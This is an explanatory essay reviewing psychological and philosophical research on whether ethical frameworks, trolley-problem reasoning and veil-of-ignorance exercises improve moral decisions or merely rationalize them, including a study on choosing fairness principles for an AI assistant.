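# Do Structured Ethical Frameworks Improve Decisions or Rationalize Prior Conclusions?

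## What ethical frameworks are for, and how rationalization can be detected

A structured ethical framework is a fixed set of principles, questions or steps that a person works through when making a moral decision. Hospitals, companies and government agencies use such frameworks, and AI developers have begun to write them into the instructions they give language models. The frameworks are meant to make people less likely to overlook things, favor themselves or treat similar cases differently than when they decide unaided. But people may decide first and go through the procedure afterward to justify the decision.

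Frameworks come in a handful of common kinds:

- A list of principles names the considerations that should count and leaves the weighing to the user. Medical ethics has the four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.
- A code sets rules for a profession or a workforce. An engineer, for instance, must disclose a financial interest in a supplier.
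- Check questions are short prompts that employees put to themselves before acting, such as "Would I be comfortable if my family read about this in the newspaper?"
- In guided deliberation, someone controls the order of discussion. A facilitator might have a hospital team establish the facts and hear from everyone affected before anybody recommends a course.
- A scoring matrix sets options against criteria, with a number in each cell. Intelligence analysts use a relative of it, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, to score evidence against rival explanations.
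- An assessment form, such as the impact assessment an agency completes before using an automated system, is a written account of likely harms and safeguards.

Ethical frameworks differ most in how much they leave to the user's judgment. Four unranked principles settle very little by themselves, while a rule against gifts worth more than $50 settles what to do about a $200 watch.

Some frameworks are useful even when they don't change any decision. A completed form is a record that an auditor or a court can read years later, and the signature shows who was responsible. Students who work through a list of principles learn a vocabulary for disagreeing with each other. A hospital could reasonably keep a form for such purposes alone, but it could not then cite the form as evidence that its decisions had improved.

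### Verdicts first, reasons second

Here, "verdict" means the decision itself, as distinct from the reasons someone offers for it. In ordinary reasoning the reasons produce the verdict, but a person who is rationalizing reaches the verdict first, chooses or weights reasons to fit it, and presents those reasons as what led to it.

In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give the example of Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, thinking that anyone so careless shouldn't be selling newspapers, that a couple of last week's papers were wet, and that everybody keeps the change when the mistake is in their favor. If she had seen a stranger keep the same $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

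Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion can be reasonable. Someone who reads that an ice cream lobby group has found that ice cream lengthens life is right to assume the study is bad and then look for the flaw. Dana's case is different because her wish for the money, which has no bearing on whether keeping it is permissible, shapes both the conclusion she favors and the standard she holds her excuses to. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two questions for diagnosing such cases. If these justifications had not been available, would the person have stayed about as confident and found others, or given up on justifying the belief at all? And if the preference had been absent, would the person still have thought the justifications good enough? They treat the answers as symptoms of rationalization rather than its definition, partly because even a strongly motivated person may abandon a conclusion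 when no minimally plausible justification turns up. A framework that rules out the plausible excuses could therefore change a verdict even when the person using it wants very much to keep it.

Many procedures leave the excuses where they were. Suppose a committee must decide whether to release a new home medical test now or delay it for another year of trials, and scores each option from 1 to 5:

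| Criterion | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 5 | 2 |
| Harm avoidance | 2 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 3 | 4 |

With equal weights, the options tie at 3.5. If benefit has a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria 0.2 each, release scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × (2 + 4 + 3) = 3.8, and delay scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × (5 + 3 + 4) = 3.2. Swapping the weights of benefit and harm avoidance reverses the totals, to 3.2 for release and 3.8 for delay. Release scores higher whenever 3 × (benefit weight − harm weight) + (autonomy weight − fairness weight) is above zero. If autonomy and fairness have equal weights, release therefore scores higher whenever benefit has even slightly more weight than harm avoidance.

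The committee can justify either verdict without falsifying a score, because each of those weightings is defensible. It has less freedom to do so if it fixes the weights before anyone has seen the options, and none if one option scores higher on every criterion, since no set of weights can then reverse the order. Hard ethical cases seldom have such an option. Ellis (2018), in a blog post with Schwitzgebel, compared rationalization to crime, which takes a motive and an opportunity, and thought that ethics supplies plenty of both. Letting users set the weights after seeing the scores gives them a clear opportunity to rationalize.

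People do seem to change which criteria they emphasize to justify a conclusion they already favor. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner on college admissions, in which some applicants had high test scores and mediocre school records and others the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rate Black applicants lower than white ones. Asked afterward which criteria mattered most, they tended to put test scores first when the Black applicant had poor test scores, and school records first when the Black applicant had a mediocre school record. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found similar behavior across six studies of hiring and admissions, covering race and gender. Participants inflated the relative value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

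People may start justifying a preference before they reach a verdict. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) reports later experiments in which such justifications also arose while participants were still evaluating the candidates, not only after they had chosen. Requiring people to write down their reasons before announcing a decision may therefore not be enough to prevent rationalization, because a preference can distort how they weigh the criteria before they decide.

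### Why psychologists expect it

The best-known theory on the subject is psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposes that quick, automatic intuitions cause most moral judgments, and that slow reasoning follows when somebody demands a justification. The reasoner then acts more like a lawyer building a case than like the judge pictured in older theories. Haidt's main example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. When interviewed, most people say at once that it was wrong. They mention birth defects, remember the contraception, try another reason, and often end by saying that they can't explain it but just know. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that other researchers dispute what these interviews show, and Haidt himself offered the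 model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact.

Haidt's model leaves room for frameworks to help. He gives reasoning a causal role when people exchange arguments, since one person's argument can set off a new intuition in another. A person alone may also reason past a first reaction if it is weak and they have attention to spare, or may find a competing intuition by imagining the situation from someone else's side. Haidt thinks these two private routes are rare in daily life but may contribute in a formal interview about a moral dilemma, where an interviewer challenges every answer. A good ethics consultation is fairly similar to such an interview. On this model, a framework is more likely to help if it gets people to argue or to take another's perspective than if one person fills it in alone.

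*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes an argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate arguments in communication. If so, people should look for support for their own side when they argue, a tendency called confirmation bias, but judge other people's arguments fairly well. The paper reviews an experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno in which participants could assign themselves either a short, pleasant task or a long, tedious one, knowing that the next person would get the other. Those who took the pleasant task rated their own conduct as fairer than the people on the receiving end rated it. The gap vanished when participants had to make the ratings while doing a second mental task, which indicates that they had otherwise used the time to think to excuse themselves.

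Having to justify a decision can also push people toward whatever is easiest to defend. In experiments by Simonson, participants chose between a cheaper beer and a better one. Adding a third beer, more expensive than the better one but no higher in quality, made the better one more popular because it was now clearly preferable to another option. The effect was stronger when participants had to justify their choice, and the choices people made for such reasons matched their previously stated preferences less well. Mercier and Sperber add that accountability makes people hold more firmly to positions they have already committed to. These findings raise doubts about frameworks that mainly ask people to explain their decisions.

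Their review also contains the most useful evidence on how to design a better framework. Koriat and his colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, then asked some for reasons supporting their answers and others for reasons against them. Those who gave supporting reasons were as overconfident as a group that gave none, presumably because people were thinking of those reasons anyway. Giving reasons against their answers made people much less overconfident. Discussion also helps, provided the group's members disagree. When everyone starts out agreeing, they add new arguments for the shared view, nobody tests them, and the group ends up more convinced.

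Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, grants that people often construct arguments for answers that intuition has already supplied. But he argues that even if reasoning began as a tool for argument, humans came to use it for reflection and for decisions about consequences. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects intuitive mistakes, so the two positions are closer than they look. An evolutionary account cannot show how often reasoning corrects these mistakes or under what instructions.

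Rationalizing may also do some good. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, agrees that people act first and then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. But he points out that instincts, habits and social norms also guide action, and often carry information the person has never put into words. In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of it toxic. A woman might follow the taboo only because others do, then explain her behavior by deciding that the fish must be dangerous. That was not her motive, but the belief is true, and she can use it to keep the fish away from her baby. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. By the same logic, a doctor who finds principles to fit a sound hunch can share it with colleagues and apply it to later cases.

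How much this helps depends on the source of the intuition. Cushman claims only that rationalizing is beneficial on average, and he measures the benefit by biological fitness, which differs from fairness to a patient or a job applicant. Writing out reasons for an intuition preserves whatever the intuition contains, whether that is a community's knowledge of poisonous fish or an admissions officer's prejudice. Researchers also disagree about how common rationalization is. Stafford's commentary on Cushman's article, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, challenged the strength of the evidence. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that rationalization is common but concede that there is no straightforward way to measure its frequency in everyday life.

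### What counts as improvement

A bridge collapse can show that someone's calculation was wrong, but few ethical decisions can be checked against an independent standard like that. Anyone testing whether a framework improves decisions therefore has to measure a proxy for decision quality.

One way to evaluate a framework is to test whether it makes judgments less sensitive to things that should not matter. For example, an order effect occurs when a person's judgment changes only because they read the same cases in a different sequence, and a framework that shrinks such effects has removed some noise or bias. Researchers can also measure self-serving judgment, the gap between how people rate their own conduct and how others rate it. They can check whether two committees with the same file reach the same verdict, count how many relevant issues people notice, or track what people do later.

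All of these measures can mislead. Users may agree only because they share a bias. People can list eight issues instead of three and still decide as before. Later conduct is closest to what most organizations care about, but it has many other causes. Researchers often settle for asking people what they intend to do, which is easier but provides much weaker evidence.

### Four tests

Random assignment, deciding by chance who uses the framework, is the most direct way to find out whether it changes anything. Hospitals that volunteer for an ethics checklist may already be more careful than others, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the checklist's effect. An effect size measures how large a difference is, not whether chance could have produced it. The most common measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread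 of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even a large effect shows only that the framework changed what the researchers measured, and whether that change is an improvement depends on the measure they chose.

To detect rationalization, researchers can change an irrelevant feature of a case and see whether people endorse different principles. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) first asked 238 students what should count when deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good, and 87% said that the victim's race should not. They then gave 88 other students a story in which a man throws a bystander in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one version, Tyrone Payton was killed to save members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, Chip Ellsworth III was killed to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra.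 Participants rated both the act and general principles, such as whether it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberal students favored the greater good more strongly when the victim was Chip (p = .002), while relatively conservative students showed no reliable difference. In another of the studies, conservatives were more willing to accept the unintended killing of civilians when the dead were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no significant effect.

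This comes close to testing what people would have accepted without their preference, using a second group of people to represent that case. The sample of 88 was small, and the team's scale combined ratings of the particular act with ratings of general principles, so some of the shift may be only in how people judged the act. The team did find the same pattern among liberals with a second story, about a crowded lifeboat, in a sample of 176. Still, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, warn in *Creative destruction in science* that a worrying number of findings in psychology and neighboring fields fail when researchers repeat the method on new people.

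Another result from Uhlmann and colleagues suggests that consistency can be a misleading measure of improvement. When participants read both versions in succession, the liberals showed the bias in their first answers, then gave matching second answers by carrying over the judgment the first name had prompted.

A third approach is to check whether the principles people state predict their verdicts. Haidt reports a study he ran with Koller and Dias in Brazil and the United States, using acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. How much an act would bother participants was a better predictor of their condemnation than what they said about harm. If stated reasons don't predict verdicts, they probably don't produce them. But successful prediction doesn't show which caused which. People who believe that life begins at conception mostly oppose abortion,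 and the belief may have caused the opposition, but Haidt observes that a gut feeling against abortion could equally have caused the belief. Asking people for their principles well before showing them the case helps somewhat, though they may have had the gut feeling for decades.

When a problem has a known answer, researchers can score people's decisions against it. The Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, has a provably correct solution that only about 10% of people find alone. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which groups that discussed the puzzle reached about 80%. In the transcripts, members changed their minds only after someone had convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Ethics committees have no answer key for checking their verdicts. The nearest substitute is to have people use a similar procedure on a factual problem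 whose answer the experimenter knows, such as the cases that researchers give to intelligence analysts.

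## Professional philosophers and the trolley problem

Researchers can look for order effects even in moral cases that have no agreed answer. Professional philosophers are an obvious group to test because they know the standard ethical principles better than almost anyone. If knowing principles steadies judgment, philosophers should be less swayed by the order of the cases.

### The two cases and the doctrine of double effect

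A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the push case, also called the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of thousands of people in which the vast majority thought it permissible to flip the switch but not to push the man.

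Philosophers most often justify the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which dates back at least to Thomas Aquinas. *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* (Nye, 2013) describes it roughly as the view that causing or allowing harm as a means to an end is harder to justify than conduct that results in harm as a side effect. A simple way to apply the distinction is to imagine the victim gone. Diverting the trolley would still save the five if nobody were on the side track, so the death there is a side effect. The plan on the bridge would fail without the man, because it needs his body to stop the trolley. Someone who rejects the doctrine can consistently judge the two acts equally acceptable or equally wrong.

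### The 2012 experiment

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave cases like these to people with graduate degrees in philosophy, academics from other fields and non-academics. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad, and the researchers varied which case came first. The table gives the percentage who rated switch and push the same.

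| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with competence or specialization in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order mattered because people hold their view of pushing more firmly than their view of the switch. After condemning pushing, people tend to condemn flipping the switch too, but they seldom approve of pushing after approving of flipping the switch. The shift looks largest among the ethics PhDs, but there were only 91 of them, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

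At the end, the researchers asked, in the abstract, whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one death as a side effect of saving several. They counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine. Of the philosophers who had seen switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen push first (p = .02).

*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports a larger shift when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases. These concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is more to blame than one who hits a tree. 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encourages unequal ratings, compared with 28% when both came in the reverse order. The ethics PhDs were only slightly steadier, at 62%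 and 29%.

If the philosophers had derived their verdicts from a settled view of the doctrine, the order of the cases should have changed neither the verdicts nor the view. Both groups had read the same cases before they reached the abstract question, so neither knew anything the other didn't. The most likely explanation is that the order changed their verdicts and they then chose a principle to match, since their view of the doctrine shifted in the direction that made their earlier ratings look principled. The experiment doesn't strictly prove this, because the order might have affected their view of the doctrine directly, perhaps by making the contrast between means and side effects more vivid.

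The order of the cases changed non-philosophers' verdicts about as much as philosophers', but did not have the same effect on their view of the doctrine. Schwitzgebel describes their answers about it as unrelated to order, while the pair mention in their later paper a tendency in the opposite direction, which they cannot explain. Schwitzgebel suspects that many non-philosophers never connected the abstract question with the trolley cases they had read much earlier. Lombrozo (2009) similarly notes that participants almost never invoke the doctrine when asked to justify their judgments, even though it accounts for some of the variation in them. The philosophers did see the connection, and Schwitzgebel thinks their training had made them better at finding principles for verdicts they had already reached. Teaching employees or students the vocabulary of an ethical framework could likewise help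 them defend their verdicts without making those verdicts more stable.

### Asking philosophers to slow down

In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and one other, either push or a variant called drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor beneath the victim. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think about arguments for and against their first inclination, and about how they might respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. This half also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering.

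People given these instructions spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for everyone else. They were also less likely to rate their two cases the same (39%, compared with 54% of the others). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that reflecting had reduced the order effect. Across all participants, 24% rated switch and push the same when switch came first, and 45% did when push came first. Philosophers were about as susceptible to the effect as other academics, and the study had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the two groups in how order affected each rating. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, had a stable opinion about it or were experts on it.

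The philosophers were just as sensitive to wording. In one problem, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar problem about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Some psychologists defend such answers as rational, because "200 will be saved" could mean "at least 200." Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem people read just as much, but those answers moved closer to an even split.

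The instructions to reflect are the closest these experiments come to a structured framework, but they demanded little, since participants could wait out the 15 seconds without thinking of any objections. Koriat's work on overconfidence, by contrast, required people to give reasons against their own answers. So the 2015 result is evidence against simply telling people to pause and consider both sides, but much weaker evidence about procedures that make them write down objections or answer a colleague's. It also shows that a procedure can change verdicts considerably without making them more stable.

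The 2015 study did not reproduce the shift in philosophers' view of the doctrine. 59% endorsed it after seeing switch first, and 62% after seeing push or drop first. The confidence interval for that difference, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes a shift as large as the 16 points of 2012. But unlike the earlier study, this one had no moral-luck cases, put the disease and nuclear problems before the question about the doctrine, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who had not heard of the earlier research faced conditions close to the original ones, too few to be conclusive.

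Some of the 2015 results suggest that people adjust principles to fit verdicts. Participants were randomly assigned to see push or drop, which differ in physical contact but not in anything the doctrine counts as relevant. Non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine more often after seeing push (60%) than after seeing drop (50%), apparently because push had left them a bigger difference in ratings to explain. For philosophers, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the case they saw did affect philosophers' answers about whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better or worse than harming them less directly. After drop, 32% called it better, compared with 22% after push. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects their principles.

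### When people care who dies

Nobody in these experiments had a reason to prefer one order of the scenarios over the other. A wish to be consistent may be enough to explain why philosophers' principles shifted, whereas the rationalization that worries hospitals and companies usually involves a preference about the outcome. The liberal students in the experiments by Uhlmann and colleagues did seem to have such a preference, since they accepted sacrificing Chip more readily than sacrificing Tyrone.

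One weakness of that comparison is that participants already held their political views, and liberals differ from conservatives in many other ways. In a further experiment, the team tried to create the preference by priming some participants with patriotism and others with multiculturalism, which means bringing those ideas to mind beforehand. They then described military action that killed civilians. When American forces killed Iraqis, the patriotic group was more likely to endorse consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it has the best consequences. When Iraqi forces killed Americans, the priming made no such difference. Because the researchers supplied the preference themselves, this is more direct evidence that it changes which principle people endorse. However, psychologists have had trouble repeating many priming experiments, so the result needs replication more than most.

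Participants in these experiments were students and members of the public, and the study doesn't show whether professional philosophers would do the same.

### Do trolley verdicts matter?

Trolley cases are artificial, and some readers may not believe that one man's body would stop a trolley. Randomizing the order of the cases spreads such doubts across both groups, so the doubts can't easily explain the difference between the groups. But the artificiality limits how far the findings apply elsewhere. Members of a hospital committee, for example, discuss a real patient, often at length, with colleagues who can object.

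In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects that the experiment probably caught fleeting or uncertain reactions. Philosophers have met these cases many times, so they should report the view they already hold. Even if that view was originally biased, an irrelevant change in order should not affect their answers, but it did. Moral philosophers aim to build theories from what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident, stable over time and mostly about ordinary cases.

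In the 2015 study, the 40% of philosophers who reported a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine were no less affected than the rest, which partly answers her. But people may not know how stable their opinions are, and professionals may be reluctant to admit that their own are unstable. Either way, the result is awkward for anyone who relies on a framework's users to recognize which of their own judgments are reliable.

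Rini also points out that most philosophers did not shift. Even the largest change in endorsement of the doctrine, from 70% to 28%, implies that about 42% of philosophers would have answered differently in the other order. For the ratings in the table, the figure is 19%. Both figures are minimums, since people who shifted in opposite directions would cancel out. Philosophers' verdicts also correlate with their broader theories. The *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion, cites data from 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, among whom consequentialists were more likely than others to endorse sacrificing one person to save more people. Their theory may guide their verdicts, or people who already find such sacrifices acceptable may be drawn to the theory.

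Later evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. In a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect looked smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers were clearly susceptible to the disease-type wording. Only laypeople were significantly influenced by whether a question mentioned the five swimmers saved from a shark or the fisherman killed, and Wiegmann concedes that this result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. The study also found little sign that philosophers judge their own actions differently from other people's, a bias that earlier researchers had reported. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may be less prone to some biases,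 but that testing is needed to find out which ones.

The wider dispute is about whether philosophers get the kind of feedback that makes people experts. Chess players find out when they have blundered, but a philosopher may never learn that an intuition about trolleys was wrong. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback. Even if they do, their judgments about trolley cases still show order effects.

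### Is it wrong to fit a principle to a verdict?

Many philosophers would say that revising a principle to fit one's verdicts is good method. In reflective equilibrium, the approach associated with Rawls, a person compares judgments about cases with general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post made essentially this objection, asking how the philosophers' behavior differed from looking for the principle that underlies our judgments. Schwitzgebel replied that people can arrive at a true principle by rationalizing, and can even defend it soundly. He was troubled that the philosophers' endorsements depended heavily on factors they would not themselves accept as relevant.

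His reply seems right about the 2012 data. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to start from considered judgments, and a judgment that depends on which case came first is a poor candidate. Many of these philosophers had known the cases for years, and those who had reached equilibrium should have given the same answers in either order. A defender could therefore not explain the results just by saying that equilibrium takes years to reach and the experiment lasted only minutes.

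The defender has better evidence in the 2015 data. Participants rated pushing the victim as worse than dropping him through a trapdoor, by 5.3 to 4.5 on the seven-point scale. If people adopted whatever principle fitted their ratings, we would expect them to say that harming someone face to face is worse. Only about one philosopher in eight did, and roughly 60% said that it made no moral difference. People evidently reject some principles that would justify their verdicts, which is part of what reflective equilibrium requires.

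Neither study tested whether a principle can change someone's judgment of a case, because participants in both judged the cases before answering questions about principles. Most ethical frameworks give people the principles first. Philosophers who had to endorse or reject the doctrine before reading any trolley case might rate the cases more consistently, or they might abandon the doctrine as soon as they disliked what it implied.

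## Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance

The trolley studies asked people about principles only after they had judged the cases. In experiments on the veil of ignorance, participants first do a short exercise meant to make them impartial, then judge the case.

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment about choosing the rules of a society without knowing who you will be in it. You don't know your wealth, health, race, sex or talents. Even a selfish person has to choose impartially in this position, because they can't tell which rules would favor them. John Rawls made the idea famous in 1971, but the economist John Harsanyi had published a version in 1955. The two disagreed about what people would choose.

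Harsanyi gave the person behind the veil an equal chance of being anyone. In a society of n people whose levels of well-being are u₁ to uₙ, that person's expected well-being is the average, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n. A self-interested person would therefore pick the same rules as a utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being. Rawls's veil hides more, including the odds. He thought people behind it would follow a rule called maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

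Suppose one policy gives three people incomes of $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and another gives them $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000. If income stands in for well-being, Harsanyi's chooser takes the second policy, because its average is $50,000 rather than $40,000. Rawls's chooser takes the first, because the poorest person has $10,000 more. Anyone who designs a practical exercise around the veil has to choose which version to use, and that choice can affect the participants' answers.

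### From thought experiment to exercise

*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments using Harsanyi's version, with 6,261 participants. In the footbridge experiment, one group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved. Their chance of surviving would be 5/6 if someone pushed the man, because the five on the track would live, and 1/6 if nobody did, because only he would live. They said what they would want the decision-maker to do, purely for their own sake, then read the ordinary footbridge case and gave their moral judgment of it. A control group read only the ordinary case.

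People who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing, more willing to take one hospital patient off oxygen to save nine others, and more likely to favor self-driving cars that minimize deaths. One experiment involved a real $200 donation, which could cure either one American or two people in India of blindness. As Huang explained in Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), participants first imagined having a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians. They then gave to the Indian charity more often than people who had not done the exercise.

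Perhaps any calculation about survival makes people think in numbers, or imagining yourself as a pedestrian makes you care more about pedestrians. To test these explanations, the team gave 735 people a case in which a self-driving car must either swerve, killing its passenger, or continue and kill nine pedestrians. One group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, which gave them an equal chance of being each of the ten people. The other group had those odds reversed, so they were 81 times as likely to be the passenger as to be any particular pedestrian (9/10 compared with 1/90). Both groups considered both perspectives and did the same kind of calculation, but the first later gave more utilitarian judgments of the ordinary case than the second.

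This comparison has a weakness, because the reversed odds give a selfish participant a reason to want the car to continue. People in that group may have carried this answer over to the second stage, a form of anchoring that would exaggerate the difference. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, reasoning about probabilities and generic perspective-taking cannot explain their results. In a later paper, they say more cautiously that such processes may contribute to the effect but can't explain all of it.

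### Age and the last ventilator

The later paper, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), tested whether the exercise reduces that bias. Its participants were Americans recruited online while US hospitals faced possible ventilator shortages. They judged whether it was acceptable for a doctor to give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived moments earlier and staff were already preparing the older patient for it. Either patient would live to 80 if given the ventilator.

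In the exercise, which the researchers assigned at random, participants imagined a 50% chance of being each patient. Giving the ventilator to the older patient is then worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 extra years of life on average, and giving it to the younger one 0.5 × 55 = 27.5. In the first study, with 414 people, 66% of those who did the exercise found it acceptable to favor the younger patient, compared with 53% of the control group. In a second study of 1,256 people the figures were 61% and 53%, and the sample was large enough to compare age groups:

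| Participant's age | Without the exercise | With the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Approval differed by 33 points between the youngest and oldest participants in the control group, but was almost identical in the group that did the exercise. However, only 37 people aged 60 or over did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks, and their 62% approval rate has a confidence interval of 46% to 76%. More people failed the checks in the exercise group than in the control group, so excluding them may have made the two groups less comparable. When Huang and colleagues included everyone, approval among the oldest rose from 33% without the exercise to 55% with it. This was still eight points below the youngest, a difference that could be due to chance.

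The convergence between age groups is better evidence of improvement than the overall rise in approval. The rise is an improvement only if favoring the younger patient is right, and many people think hospitals should treat patients in the order they arrive. But people on both sides can agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the age of the person judging.

Still, the older participants may have sincerely cared more about respecting the order of arrival, rather than being selfish. In a 2020 survey, *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, respondents of all ages on average allotted more ventilators to younger patients, which suggests that older people don't object to favoring the young as such. The gap between the age groups closed because older people moved toward the answer that already suited the young, but agreement alone doesn't show that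 a verdict is sound. An instruction always to treat the first arrival would also have closed the gap, with the opposite result.

### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

People can also use the veil to choose a general principle, as Rawls intended. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five online studies at DeepMind with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting task with an AI assistant and three bots, which were usually described as other people. The four players had fields ranging from sparse to dense, and participants were told that their bonus would grow with their harvest. They chose whether the assistant should help the worst-placed players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with dense fields. Some participants chose before learning which field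 they had, and others after.

Participants who didn't know their field were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. In the second study, their odds of doing so (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 2.6 times those of the control group. Three of the other studies found the same effect, including one where participants steered a character around a virtual field and one where they knew the other players were bots.

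After the harvest, the researchers assigned everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people whose principle had helped them in the first round but would not help them in the next. Of those in the second study who had originally chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of the veil group kept to that principle, compared with 30% of the control group. Of those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept to it.

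These figures suggest that the veil made people's original choices less self-interested, which is useful, but they don't show that it makes people more committed to their principles. The control participants in this comparison had known that helping the worst-off would help them, and those who chose it for that reason had good reason to drop it later. People behind the veil couldn't have chosen it for that reason. Keeping to a principle was also easy, because the second round was hypothetical.

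Weidinger and colleagues think that concern for fairness explains the choices. In their first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a statistical measure of fit, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing and seeing the results, so some may be rationalizations. The fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only bar charts of the outcomes, gives a reason to suspect this. The veil no longer reliably changed what people chose, yet those behind it still mentioned fairness more often. Taken at face value, the framework changed the reasons people gave more clearly than their decisions, though with 196 people in the analysis, the study may have missed a real effect on choices.

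### Does the exercise build in its answer?

Critics can object that the design of Huang's version of the exercise determines the verdict. If you are equally likely to be any of six people, your chance of surviving is the number of survivors divided by six, so the option that saves more people always gives you better odds. Asking what you would selfishly want is then the same as asking which option saves more lives. Self-interest gives you no reason to care that pushing uses a man's body as a means, and someone who thinks this makes pushing wrong will say that the exercise leaves out the main issue.

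Philosophers also disagree about the verdict that veil-of-ignorance reasoning encourages. In a 2020 survey on PhilPeople, 22% of 1,740 respondents favored pushing the man and 56% opposed it. The survey shows that an increase in approval of pushing isn't obviously progress, though philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases are too unstable to establish which answer is correct.

The ventilator exercise depends on a further choice by its designers, who spelled out in the instructions how many years each patient would gain. That information favors the younger patient. If participants cared only about surviving, both options would give them the same 50% chance. Rawls's rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome, also favors the younger patient, since dying at 65 is better than dying at 25. The rule gives no answer in the footbridge case because somebody dies either way.

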